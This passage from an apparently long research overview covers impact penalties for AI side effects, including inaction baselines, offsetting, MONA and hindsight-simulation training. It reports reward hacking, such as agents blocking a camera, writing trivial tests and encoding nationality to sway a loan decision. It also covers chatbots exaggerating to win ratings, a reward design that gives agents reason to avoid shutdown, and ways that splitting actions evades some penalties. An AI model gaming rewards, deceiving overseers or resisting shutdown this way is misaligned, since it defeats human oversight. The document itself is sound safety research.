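Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, adds a driving case. An agent is rewarded for getting a car from A to B along a straight road. The agent accelerates, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian on the crossing, so the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent now does nothing.

The penalties work out as they did in the door example. Stepwise rollouts penalize the agent for the collision when it accelerates. After that the collision is the default, so driving on adds no penalty and braking, if anything, counts as a further change. The initial baseline compares with a world where the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian gets across, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light and accelerate again afterwards. Unlike in the door example, where the wind broke the vase, the harm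 here comes from the agent's own momentum and happens when the agent takes the action called "doing nothing".

Armstrong objected in the comments that the example requires some notion of what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies up off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, including effects on pigeons, and that the deviation measure should assign a larger penalty to hitting the pedestrian. Relative reachability and attainable utility do this because hitting the pedestrian removes more options.

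The initial baseline can miss delayed harms too. It doesn't look ahead, so it catches a harm only if the harm has appeared by the last comparison. In the door example, the vase breaks before the agent reaches the store, so the baseline catches it. If the wind needed an hour to break the vase and the walk took ten minutes, the episode would end with the vase intact, and an agent that could still run back in time to save it would have lost no options either. A rollout from the final state would reveal the later break, but it would require a forecast.

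### What the 2020 experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues built the initial baseline into a reward for keeping future tasks possible. They reasoned that side effects matter because someone may later want something else from the same environment. For example, a broken vase can't be used to hold flowers. The agent therefore earns extra reward based on how quickly it could reach various goal states from its current state.

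Taken alone, this reward would have the agent snatching sushi from customers, since some future task might involve the sushi. They therefore imagine a reference agent that has done nothing so far, and cap the reward at what that agent could achieve. In a deterministic environment, the reward for one goal state is

min( γⁿ, γᵐ )

where n is the number of steps to the goal from the actual state and m the number from the baseline state. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline, γᵐ is 0 for any goal that needs the dish, and saving it earns nothing. If a goal is three steps away in the baseline and five steps away in fact, the agent gets γ⁵ instead of γ³ and loses about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. This shortfall is the same quantity that relative reachability penalizes, so in deterministic environments the two approaches give the same incentives.

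The cap also gives a short proof that an agent with no task has no reason to interfere. At every step, the reward for a goal is at most γᵐ, and an agent that has done nothing gets exactly γᵐ, so doing nothing is optimal. The proof does not carry over to environments with randomness.

They tested the reward on five gridworlds: the sushi belt, a vase on the shortest path, the box the agent can push into a corner, and two box-pushing puzzles, one with two coins to collect and one with three. In the puzzles, pushing boxes against walls is a shortcut that leaves the boxes stuck. The numbers are interferences per episode for the sushi level and side effects per episode for the rest.

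| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no cap, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, capped, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no cap, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, capped, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

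The cap removes nearly all the interference. The neural network, which estimates the distance to each goal, can handle the level that the exact method can't fit in memory, but it still leaves an average of one box stuck per episode.

These results don't test the door example. Only the sushi level changes without the agent acting, and the delayed event there is one the agent should leave alone. In the other four levels, everything that happens is an immediate effect of the agent's actions, and the capped and uncapped agents score the same. Krakovna and colleagues also didn't include an agent with a stepwise baseline, so their recommendation rests on analysis alone. That analysis is short enough to check by hand, as above, so the missing experiment matters little for the door example itself. The analysis doesn't show how many real tasks resemble the door, but a gridworld experiment wouldn't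 have shown that either.

### The vase goes back on the belt

A drawback of the initial baseline is that the agent may also undo things it was supposed to do. Krakovna and colleagues found this in 2018, on a level where a vase rides along a belt and breaks at the end. Rescuing the vase from the belt earns the agent 50, and it can move around at no cost during the 20 steps of an episode. They scaled the results so that the best behaviour scored 1 and a broken vase scored 0. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98.

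With the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

An agent that never acted would have let the vase break, so after a few steps the baseline contains a broken vase. States with a broken vase are close to that baseline, but to reach them from the actual state, the agent would first have to break the vase. If that takes three steps, each of those states is about 3 percent less reachable, and the agent is penalized for making a broken vase harder to obtain.

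The amount is tiny, but once the agent has collected its reward of 50, no remaining reward outweighs it. Any β above zero makes the agent put the vase back, which is why tuning didn't help.

Some measures did not fail. Without discounting, the agent could still break an intact vase, so nothing has become unreachable and a penalty on losses alone is zero. The next table compares these results with those from the box and off-switch levels, all with the initial inaction baseline. The cruder "return to baseline" measure tests only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state.

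| Deviation measure | Vase on the belt | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to baseline, undiscounted | pass | fail | pass |
| Return to baseline, discounted | fail | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, only losses | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, only losses | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, all changes | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, only losses | mixed | pass | fail |
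| Attainable utility, all changes | fail | pass | pass |

No row passes all three. Krakovna and colleagues say the mixed result is probably an accident of incomplete learning. They rank undiscounted relative reachability among the best combinations across the sushi, belt and box levels, but it doesn't penalize any change that the agent could reverse, and under the version that makes the agent leave the vase alone, the agent also disables its off-switch. If the penalty also counts gains in reachability, the agent leaves the switch alone but puts the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, the agent passes the belt level under every measure.

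### Undoing the means, keeping the end

Closing the door and putting the vase back are both offsetting, because each reverses something the agent did earlier. Vika distinguishes them by whether the reversed effect is part of the objective. The agent should close the door because having it open was not the goal of going to the store. It should not put the vase back on the belt, since the task was to save the vase.

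Neither the stepwise nor the initial inaction baseline accounts for the agent's objective, so the first removes the incentive for all offsetting and the second allows all of it. Switching from stepwise to initial inaction penalizes delayed effects that were missed before, but it also lets the agent undo effects the designer wanted. Using the starting state as the baseline would handle both examples, since the vase is whole at the start in each, but it would again give the agent a reason to take away people's sushi.

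This changed Krakovna's view. The 2018 experiments had seemed to show that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but by the time of the AXRP interview Krakovna no longer thought it was the right choice and was "less excited" about the belt level as a test.

A single task can also call for both kinds of behaviour. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, had earlier devised a test case in which an AI sets up a nuclear power plant that also causes pollution. The AI should clean up the pollution and leave the electricity on, although a world without the AI would have had neither.

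Undoing a change can also do damage. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions that rely on the change. If an agent diverts a stream by mistake and a village grows up along the new course, sending the water back years later would harm the village. They consider short-term offsetting mostly harmless and often welcome, but long-term offsetting dangerous. As a compromise, they let the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead, compare the plan with doing nothing over the same period, and then start again. An agent on its way to the store would close the door within that period. But the penalty misses harm that appears after the period ends, and the agent may still put the vase back before then.

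### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to fix this by changing the task reward and keeping the baseline. Unlike side effects, the task's effects are part of what the agent should do, so it seems fair to expect the reward to cover them. On the belt level, the agent would get 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 for taking it off the belt.

If the agent breaks the vase now, it loses 1 per step and avoids a penalty of β times a small deviation. If the deviation is at most 0.03, as in the three-step example, the vase stays safe for any β up to about 33. If gains in reachability count too, and half of all states contain an intact vase, the deviation is about a half, because the rescue has made all of those states reachable again. The vase is then safe only if β is below about 2.

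Rewarding the state also removes a loophole. In Krakovna's first version of the level, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. Krakovna stopped this by making a vase that was put back on the belt travel ahead of the agent, which could never catch up with it, and came to regard the reward as the real problem.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the agent for every step after completion solves the problem. The finished state can itself have side effects, and a reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it pursue that state regardless of the damage. Many tasks also have no finished state, such as running a chemical plant where the controller earns reward for continued output. And an agent that earns reward for every step after completion loses reward if it is switched off,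 so the repair gives it a new reason to avoid shutdown.

Filan raised a further difficulty. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the benefits are people's longer lives and whatever they do with the extra time. These are all differences from a world without the AI, and a reward that protects them would have to specify them. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a method that would help in some cases, though they designed it so that a low-impact AI could be useful at all. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. R then compares only worlds where the announcement is made, with and without the AI. The owners are rich in both, as is anyone they have since employed, so the AI is not penalized for the wealth and gains nothing by undoing it. This requires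 that success without the AI not be too unlikely. A random pick from a thousand stocks has a one in a thousand chance of being the best, which may be likely enough, but a world in which someone finds a cancer cure by luck is a much stranger one to compare with.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to decide which effects the agent may offset. The agent would not be allowed to undo anything downstream of the goal state, but it could offset the rest. In the door example, the broken vase is downstream of the open door but not of arriving at the store, so the agent may prevent it. Someone has to supply the graph, and the proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

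### Restarting the baseline

If the designer can't rewrite the reward function, Vika proposes restarting the baseline each time the agent receives a reward. After the agent takes the vase off the belt and receives its reward of 50, the penalty compares the outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase would stay safe on the floor, so putting it back on the belt counts as damage. The new baseline must still account for how the world would change after the reward. In a reply to a summary of the post, Vika stressed that comparing with the rewarded state itself would amount to a starting-state baseline and bring back interference.

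This design needs a rollout at each restart and at the end of the episode, because otherwise any harm still to come becomes part of the new baseline and goes unpenalized. It also needs rewards to be rare and to mark real completion. Designers often add small rewards for progress, known as shaping, to speed up learning. If the shopping agent got a small reward for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open. The rollout would penalize the agent for the vase at that point, and closing the door afterward would not reduce the penalty. With a reward at every step, the design becomes the stepwise baseline again.

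Krakovna called this sort of resetting "a bit hacky" in the interview.

### A penalty that depends on the clock

The initial baseline also violates the Markov property, the standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward depends on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. The stepwise baseline satisfies this assumption because it depends only on the previous state, whereas the initial baseline changes with the number of steps that have passed. For example, a rescued vase standing on the floor matches the initial baseline fairly well at step 2, when the vase in the idle world is still riding along the belt. The same state matches it badly at step 15, when the vase in the idle world is in pieces.

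Vika offers two ways around this. One is to pick a state at random from the predicted idle future and use it as the baseline throughout, which requires a model of only the no-op. But this fixes the comparison at one moment, which may be a bad one. In the sushi restaurant, if the chosen state is from early on, the dish is still on the belt, and the agent again has a reason to keep it from the customer.

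The other way is to compute one penalty at the start by comparing the predicted effects of the agent's whole policy with those of inaction. A reader asked how this would simplify learning, since the penalty depends on the entire policy. Vika suggested drawing a random number N, running both policies forward N steps in the model, and comparing the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, including the effects of everything the agent might do.

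In return, this comparison handles the door well. A policy of closing the door on the way out leaves the vase intact and incurs no penalty for it, while a policy of leaving the door open leads to a broken vase. The comparison also takes into account the soup robot's plan to switch off the burner, so the robot isn't penalized for a fire that never happens. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's original proposal, which compared two whole futures.

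### Objections and later work

A world in which the agent never acts can be unsafe. Suppose the initial state is the moment an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. The car would crash if the agent did nothing from then on. Lindner and colleagues give this as a case where the initial baseline is as unsafe as the stepwise one. An impact measure that counts gains would even penalize the agent for keeping the car on the road.

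In the interview, Krakovna doubted that the idle world stays a relevant comparison for an agent that acts continuously, and disliked that the penalty depends on how much time has passed. Krakovna expected measures based on options to last, but would not have been surprised if a better penalty used a baseline that nobody had yet thought of.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong's reply to Vika's post, describes a flaw that the two baselines share. A robot has to stand on a blue button eight squares away. The penalty is the change in attainable utility for a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button, which is seven squares from the start. The direct route to blue passes within three squares of red. At that point the robot could reach red sooner than if it had stayed idle, so the attainable utility is γ³ instead of γ⁷, and the robot is penalized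 for an ability it does not intend to use. If it could easily block its own movement towards red for a few turns, it would do so and walk past without penalty. The robot would then be responding to the penalty formula rather than to its impact, because it would be preventing itself from doing something it would never do. Since this happens under both baselines, it does not favor either one.

Researchers have followed the 2020 recommendation only to a limited extent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used the stepwise baseline in 2025, partly to avoid penalizing a single action repeatedly.

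There is a way to avoid repeated penalties and still let the agent undo its effects. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) studies penalties whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the formula for one step as

γ · d(next state, next baseline) − d(current state, current baseline)

The agent receives a penalty when it moves away from the baseline and an offsetting reward when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves γᵀ times the final deviation. Suppose an open door counts as 0.1 and a broken vase as 1, with no discounting. The agent loses 0.1 for opening the door and regains 0.1 for closing it. If it leaves the door open and the vase breaks, its total penalty is 1.1 by the time it arrives. In the paper's gridworld tests, such penalties prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks. With the initial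 inaction baseline, however, an agent that has rescued a vase also receives the offsetting reward for putting it back on the belt.

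## Leaving long-run consequences to a judge with foresight

Inaction rollouts and the initial inaction baseline both compare the actual world with an imagined one, and each comparison fails in some cases. In a third remedy, which avoids this comparison, a person or a model standing in for one judges where an action is likely to lead, and the agent's reward depends on that judgement.

Researchers developed these methods mainly to stop AI systems from earning reward in ways nobody wanted, but they also address the problem of delayed harm. They are not impact penalties, because they don't measure deviation from a baseline state.

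A judge with foresight can get several of the earlier examples right. If the judge knows that the belt ends in a drop, it can penalize the robot arm as soon as the arm sets a vase on the belt. It also expects the household robot to turn off the burner under the soup, so it doesn't penalize the robot for a fire that won't happen. And if it understands why the agent took a vase off a belt, it can see that the agent shouldn't put the vase back.

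The weakness of this approach is that the judge has to notice the long-run consequences. A judge who doesn't know where the belt ends, for example, will approve of using it. Relative reachability doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because it penalizes the loss of a vase even if nobody thought about vases.

### Training on single steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high return through an undesired plan with at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because rewarding a later step also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible.

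MONA cuts that link. Training treats each action as an episode of its own:

1. The agent acts and receives whatever immediate reward the environment gives.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without observing what follows from it. This estimate is the approval.
3. Training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, and ignores all later rewards.

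The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer understands the purpose of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present state and approval, but not any later state or reward. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The simplest test is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The designer wants the agent to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn the reward twice.

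Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps and the cheat takes 15. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the cheat because its total is 1.85, compared with 0.95 for the honest route. In MONA, the approval is the value of the next position to an agent that does what the designer wants, so it doesn't count the second box. A first move along the honest route leaves four steps, worth 0.96, and the total after the cost of the move is 0.95. If a first move towards the camera leaves six steps, the total is 0.93.

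*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from results that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and did what the designer wanted in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. However, the overseer in this test was perfect, because the approval came from a policy already known to be right.

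The other two tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and far less capable overseers. In the first of these, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a sorting program, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. This agent scored lower than the other agent when each was graded on its own tests, but higher on good tests that neither had seen.

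In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never penalized either agent.

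In these two tasks, both training methods received the same rewards, including the overseer's ratings. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step influenced the first. The experiments therefore show more about the effects of short-sighted training than about what a far-sighted judge adds.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A judge's forecast can also be wrong because the AI has influenced it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in chatbots that give advice. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Someone who rates advice on receiving it is rating how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

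Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation postpones the rating until after a simulated outcome. The chatbot first advises a simulated customer, who then decides what to buy, if anything. A world model, which predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted. Its prediction does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product. An evaluator then compares two such interactions and chooses the better one, and these choices train the chatbot. In the comparison condition, the evaluator chooses before learning the result.

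Liang and colleagues used three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, the customer had three options, with features that the chatbot could see but the customer could not. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as both the evaluator and the world model. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.

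In the shopping setting, training Llama 2 7B, one of the two chatbots, on immediate ratings raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings gave satisfaction of 0.41 and true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the results, so the method can work with a fairly poor simulator, at least in this setting.

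They also ran a study in which 200 people shopped with help from a second chatbot, Llama 3 8B, trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, people were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, which is why immediate ratings fail as a training signal.

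The delay here is short, though, because participants learned the result right after their decision. The harm also fell on the person giving the rating. Side effects often harm someone else, and an evaluator will lower the rating for that harm only if the simulation includes it.

### Whether the judge should see what happens

Liang and colleagues want the evaluator to see consequences, which directly conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' warning that approval must not depend on them.

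Farquhar and colleagues tested this danger on the loan task. Instead of having the overseer rate the summary, they had a frozen model, which no longer learned, read it and decide on the loan. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Training was still short-sighted, but the reward hack returned because the approval now included the later reward in the first step.

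They also respond to hindsight simulation, which in their view addresses undesired actions that pay off in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to have the judge rely only on foresight and to handle single-step problems in other ways.

In the shopping experiment, the chatbot's words influence the customer's choice, which determines the result the evaluator sees. The same kind of influence led to failure in the loan task, where the reward favours discrimination. It does no damage in the shopping experiment because the result is close to what the customer wants. The safety of judging with hindsight is therefore limited by how well good outcomes are measured, and the safety of using foresight is limited by the judge's understanding.

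This is a drawback of using hindsight to judge side effects, because nobody can list everything an outcome should be checked for. If a simulation leaves out the vase, or stops while the vase is still on the belt, the evaluator has no reason to object. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but their proof concerns the user's own utility. They also concede that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

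Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Other designs fall between this pure forecast and observing the result. For example, the overseer could consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. This would give the overseer more knowledge, but traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the hack unknowingly.

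### The cost of not planning ahead

An agent that learns only from single steps misses strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that their method, MONA, could produce that move, and they accept that MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

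Part of the case for MONA is theoretical. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state under optimal play, an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. If the approval equals the value of the next state with a human expert acting from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, though how well it does depends on the overseer.

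Farquhar and colleagues also answer that a system can earn high measured reward while performing badly, as happened in the programming task. Where the reward is reliable, as in Go, short-sighted training lowers performance and brings little benefit. They intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of 2025. They did not recommend it for the 2025 systems, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

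A designer can also compromise by training the agent to optimize over a fixed number of steps and relying on approval to account for later consequences. In Camera Dropbox, a noisier overseer made the short-sighted agent fail more often. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without cheating, but a still longer one brought the cheating back. The designer has to find a horizon long enough to perform well but short enough to avoid cheating, which is harder when nobody can recognize the cheating.

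Heath tried overseers that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. With the best of them, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designer wanted in only 11.9 percent of cases. The agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has barely learned the task will not have learned to cheat at it either. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much worse an agent behaves under an imperfect judge.

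### Harm the judge does not foresee

Short-sighted training removes the incentive to plan a harm, but the robot arm never planned to break the vase.

In such cases, MONA can do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a vase breaks. Ordinary training counts that later loss, so the arm learns to use the rack. MONA discards the loss because it arrives two steps later, so protecting the vase depends on the overseer foreseeing the fall. Extending the training horizon by two steps would save this vase, but not one on a longer belt.

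*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how well a language model would do as the judge. Its agents buy stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. In some quarters, customers who receive less than they ordered gradually reduce their later orders, and three weeks of 10 percent shortfalls lose the wholesaler two thirds of these customers' business. An agent can prevent this by turning on cover, which buys missing goods locally at about two and a half times the usual price. Each business also has a normal quarter that looks identical on the first morning, which makes it possible to separate a response to the delayed loss from a general drift in behaviour.

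Nine models were tested over a total of 323 quarters with such customers. In 69 of these quarters (21.4 percent), the model wrote that the falling orders were connected to its own earlier shortfalls. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 (3.7 percent of the total). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. After the first two weeks, no model reliably increased its cover more in the quarters with delayed losses than in the normal ones.

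These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had already turned on full cover and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5 percent of its customers' products, which left them little to correct. The lost orders also reduce the agent's own profit, so they are a delayed cost of the task rather than a side effect. Still, the agents had more reason to look for this loss than they have to look for harm that their score leaves out.

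For a judge, 21.4 percent is the more relevant number, since a judge has to recognize the link but not act on it. It measures judging ability only indirectly, because the agents' notes don't record everything that influenced them and nobody asked the agents to look for delayed effects. But the agents were explaining a fall in orders that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting one.

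Training on results did change behaviour. Bansal and colleagues restarted recorded quarters between day 60 and day 85 and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on whether it finished with more profit than the original run. On a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew cover 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. The gain in profit was uncertain, at $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. MONA rules out this kind of learning from later outcomes, but here it helped with a delayed harm that the outcome measure counted.

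### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A judge who evaluates each action sensibly may still approve a sequence that nobody would have accepted as a whole. For example, each of ninety decisions to drain one hundredth of a reservoir may be reasonable, though together they would drain most of it. *MONA* offers some protection, since an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to split a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still stumble on the first part of such a plan and then exploit it. If the Camera Dropbox agent found the camera blocked and a second box one push from the hole, it would push the box in for the immediate reward of 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider a hack found by accident much less dangerous than one the agent has searched for.

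That reply works for reward hacking, where the harm requires a plan. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) show that side effects can accumulate without one. They gave 19 language models documents from 52 professional fields and asked for an edit and then its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is a change that the task did not require. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits.

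The table shows the percentage of the document that survived, scored with a measure built for each field. The last column shows the calculated percentage that would have survived if every round trip had destroyed the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | At the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
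| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

The first three were among the strongest models of early 2026, and together they lost about a quarter of the content. A short test would not have shown how much they differ from the others. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

The last column helps readers avoid reading too much into the decline. According to *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a lower success rate on longer tasks does not by itself show that long-horizon failure has a special mechanism. Here the damage grew more slowly than the first round trip would predict, so ordinary uncorrected errors are enough to explain the decline.

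Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, which should help a judge who checks each edit. But when they had GPT 5.4 rate the similarity of two versions of a document, its ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in their specialized measure. A general-purpose model would therefore have been an unreliable judge of this damage even when given both versions.

Programming agents show a similar drift. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs to meet new requirements, with 196 requirements across 36 problems. In 77 percent of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex, which makes later changes harder. Telling the agents at every step to write good code improved their initial programs, reducing redundant code by up to about a third, but did not slow the decline.

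For this reason, *PASTABench* (2026) criticizes safety evaluations that treat each action in isolation. It also criticizes those that give a verdict only when the sequence of actions is over. Its test cases mark the turn where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm, and a useful judge has to object between the two.

To catch side effects that accumulate, the judge needs the history as well as the latest action. A judge who compares the reservoir's level today only with yesterday's sees a one percent change and misses the total loss since the agent started. Choosing what to compare against is the same as choosing between the stepwise and initial inaction baselines, except that a judge can make both comparisons and decide which changes the task required.

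## Whether many small penalties add up to one large one

If an agent drains a reservoir one hundredth at a time, a stepwise penalty never measures the total change from the original level, so the designer has to hope that the separate penalties add up to the penalty for draining it all at once. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner argued that they do, based on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

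The argument is sound for the formula in that post. It fails for several similar-looking formulas, and even a correct total does not limit how much the agent changes its environment.

### The detour is never shorter

The post's method evaluates every action in a plan at the same moment, the end of the plan. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. The penalty for crossing the room compares two predictions. In one, the agent opens the door and then waits until the end. In the other, it also crosses the room before waiting.

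Take one auxiliary reward function and a plan of n actions. Write hₖ for the attainable utility at the end if the agent carries out the first k actions and then does nothing. So h₀ belongs to an agent that never acts, and hₙ to one that completes the plan. The penalty for action k is |hₖ − hₖ₋₁|, and the penalties for the whole plan satisfy

|h₁ − h₀| + |h₂ − h₁| + … + |hₙ − hₙ₋₁| ≥ |hₙ − h₀|

Without the absolute value bars, the left side would equal hₙ − h₀, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. The bars can only increase the sum, because falls no longer cancel rises.

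The same rule applies when actions are divided more finely. If the agent splits action k into two halves and the value after the first half is m, the penalties for the two halves add up to |m − hₖ₋₁| + |hₖ − m|, which is at least |hₖ − hₖ₋₁|. The designer can therefore start from a coarse division of the plan that gives a sensible penalty, and no finer division will give a smaller total. The inequality holds for each auxiliary reward function, so it also holds for their average. It still holds if the penalty counts only losses.

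The right side of the inequality is the penalty under the initial inaction baseline at the end of the plan. A stepwise penalty of this kind is therefore at least as strict as that baseline at that moment. It is often stricter because it still counts changes that reverse each other, as with the double penalty for opening and closing the door.

The result is slightly weaker when outcomes are random. If the model's probabilities are right, the inequality holds on average over many runs, but it can fail in a single run. For example, an action with a one percent chance of bursting a dam and causing damage of size 1 receives a penalty of 0.01. If the dam bursts, the next baseline already includes the flood, so the total penalty for that damage remains 0.01.

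### Why every prediction must end at the same time

The cancellation works because each hₖ appears as the same number in two neighbouring penalties. This requires both predictions to end on the same date. If each prediction instead runs for a fixed number of steps after its own action, the end date moves later with each action and the numbers no longer match.

In this hypothetical case, the penalties add up to zero. An agent can empty a full reservoir by opening ten valves, one per step from step 1 to step 10. Each valve releases a tenth of the water five steps after the agent opens it. Every prediction looks only three steps past the action, so it misses the release that the action causes.

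At step 7, the prediction runs to step 10. By then the first five valves have released their water in both futures, and the seventh has released none in either, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for every other valve, so the agent's total penalty is zero even though the reservoir is empty at step 15.

The error arises because predictions that should cancel end at different steps. After the agent opens the seventh valve, the predicted level at step 10 is 0.5. At step 8, the same future becomes the baseline, but the prediction now runs to step 11. By then the sixth valve has also released its water, and the predicted level is 0.4. No penalty counts the 0.1 drop between those steps. If every prediction ran to step 20, each valve would add a penalty of 0.1 and the total would be 1.

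The planners in the gridworld experiments of Turner and colleagues avoided this because they predicted up to time step 9 from whatever step they were at. A penalty without rollouts also adds up correctly if only the agent can change anything, since waiting then doesn't alter any prediction. The rollout value RV averages over the whole predicted future, and its weights move along with the agent, but the only loss here is the usual discount. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is about 0.095 for each valve and 0.95 for all ten.

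### When splitting pays

The triangle inequality concerns plain differences, but many other formulas also give a larger penalty for a larger change. A designer might choose one for good reasons without noticing how it affects small steps. The next table shows a total change of size 1, made in equal steps in the same direction. It assumes one auxiliary reward function, a common end date and no discounting. The figures are arithmetic illustrations, not experimental results.

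| Penalty for a step of size x | One step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x, or nothing if x is below 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
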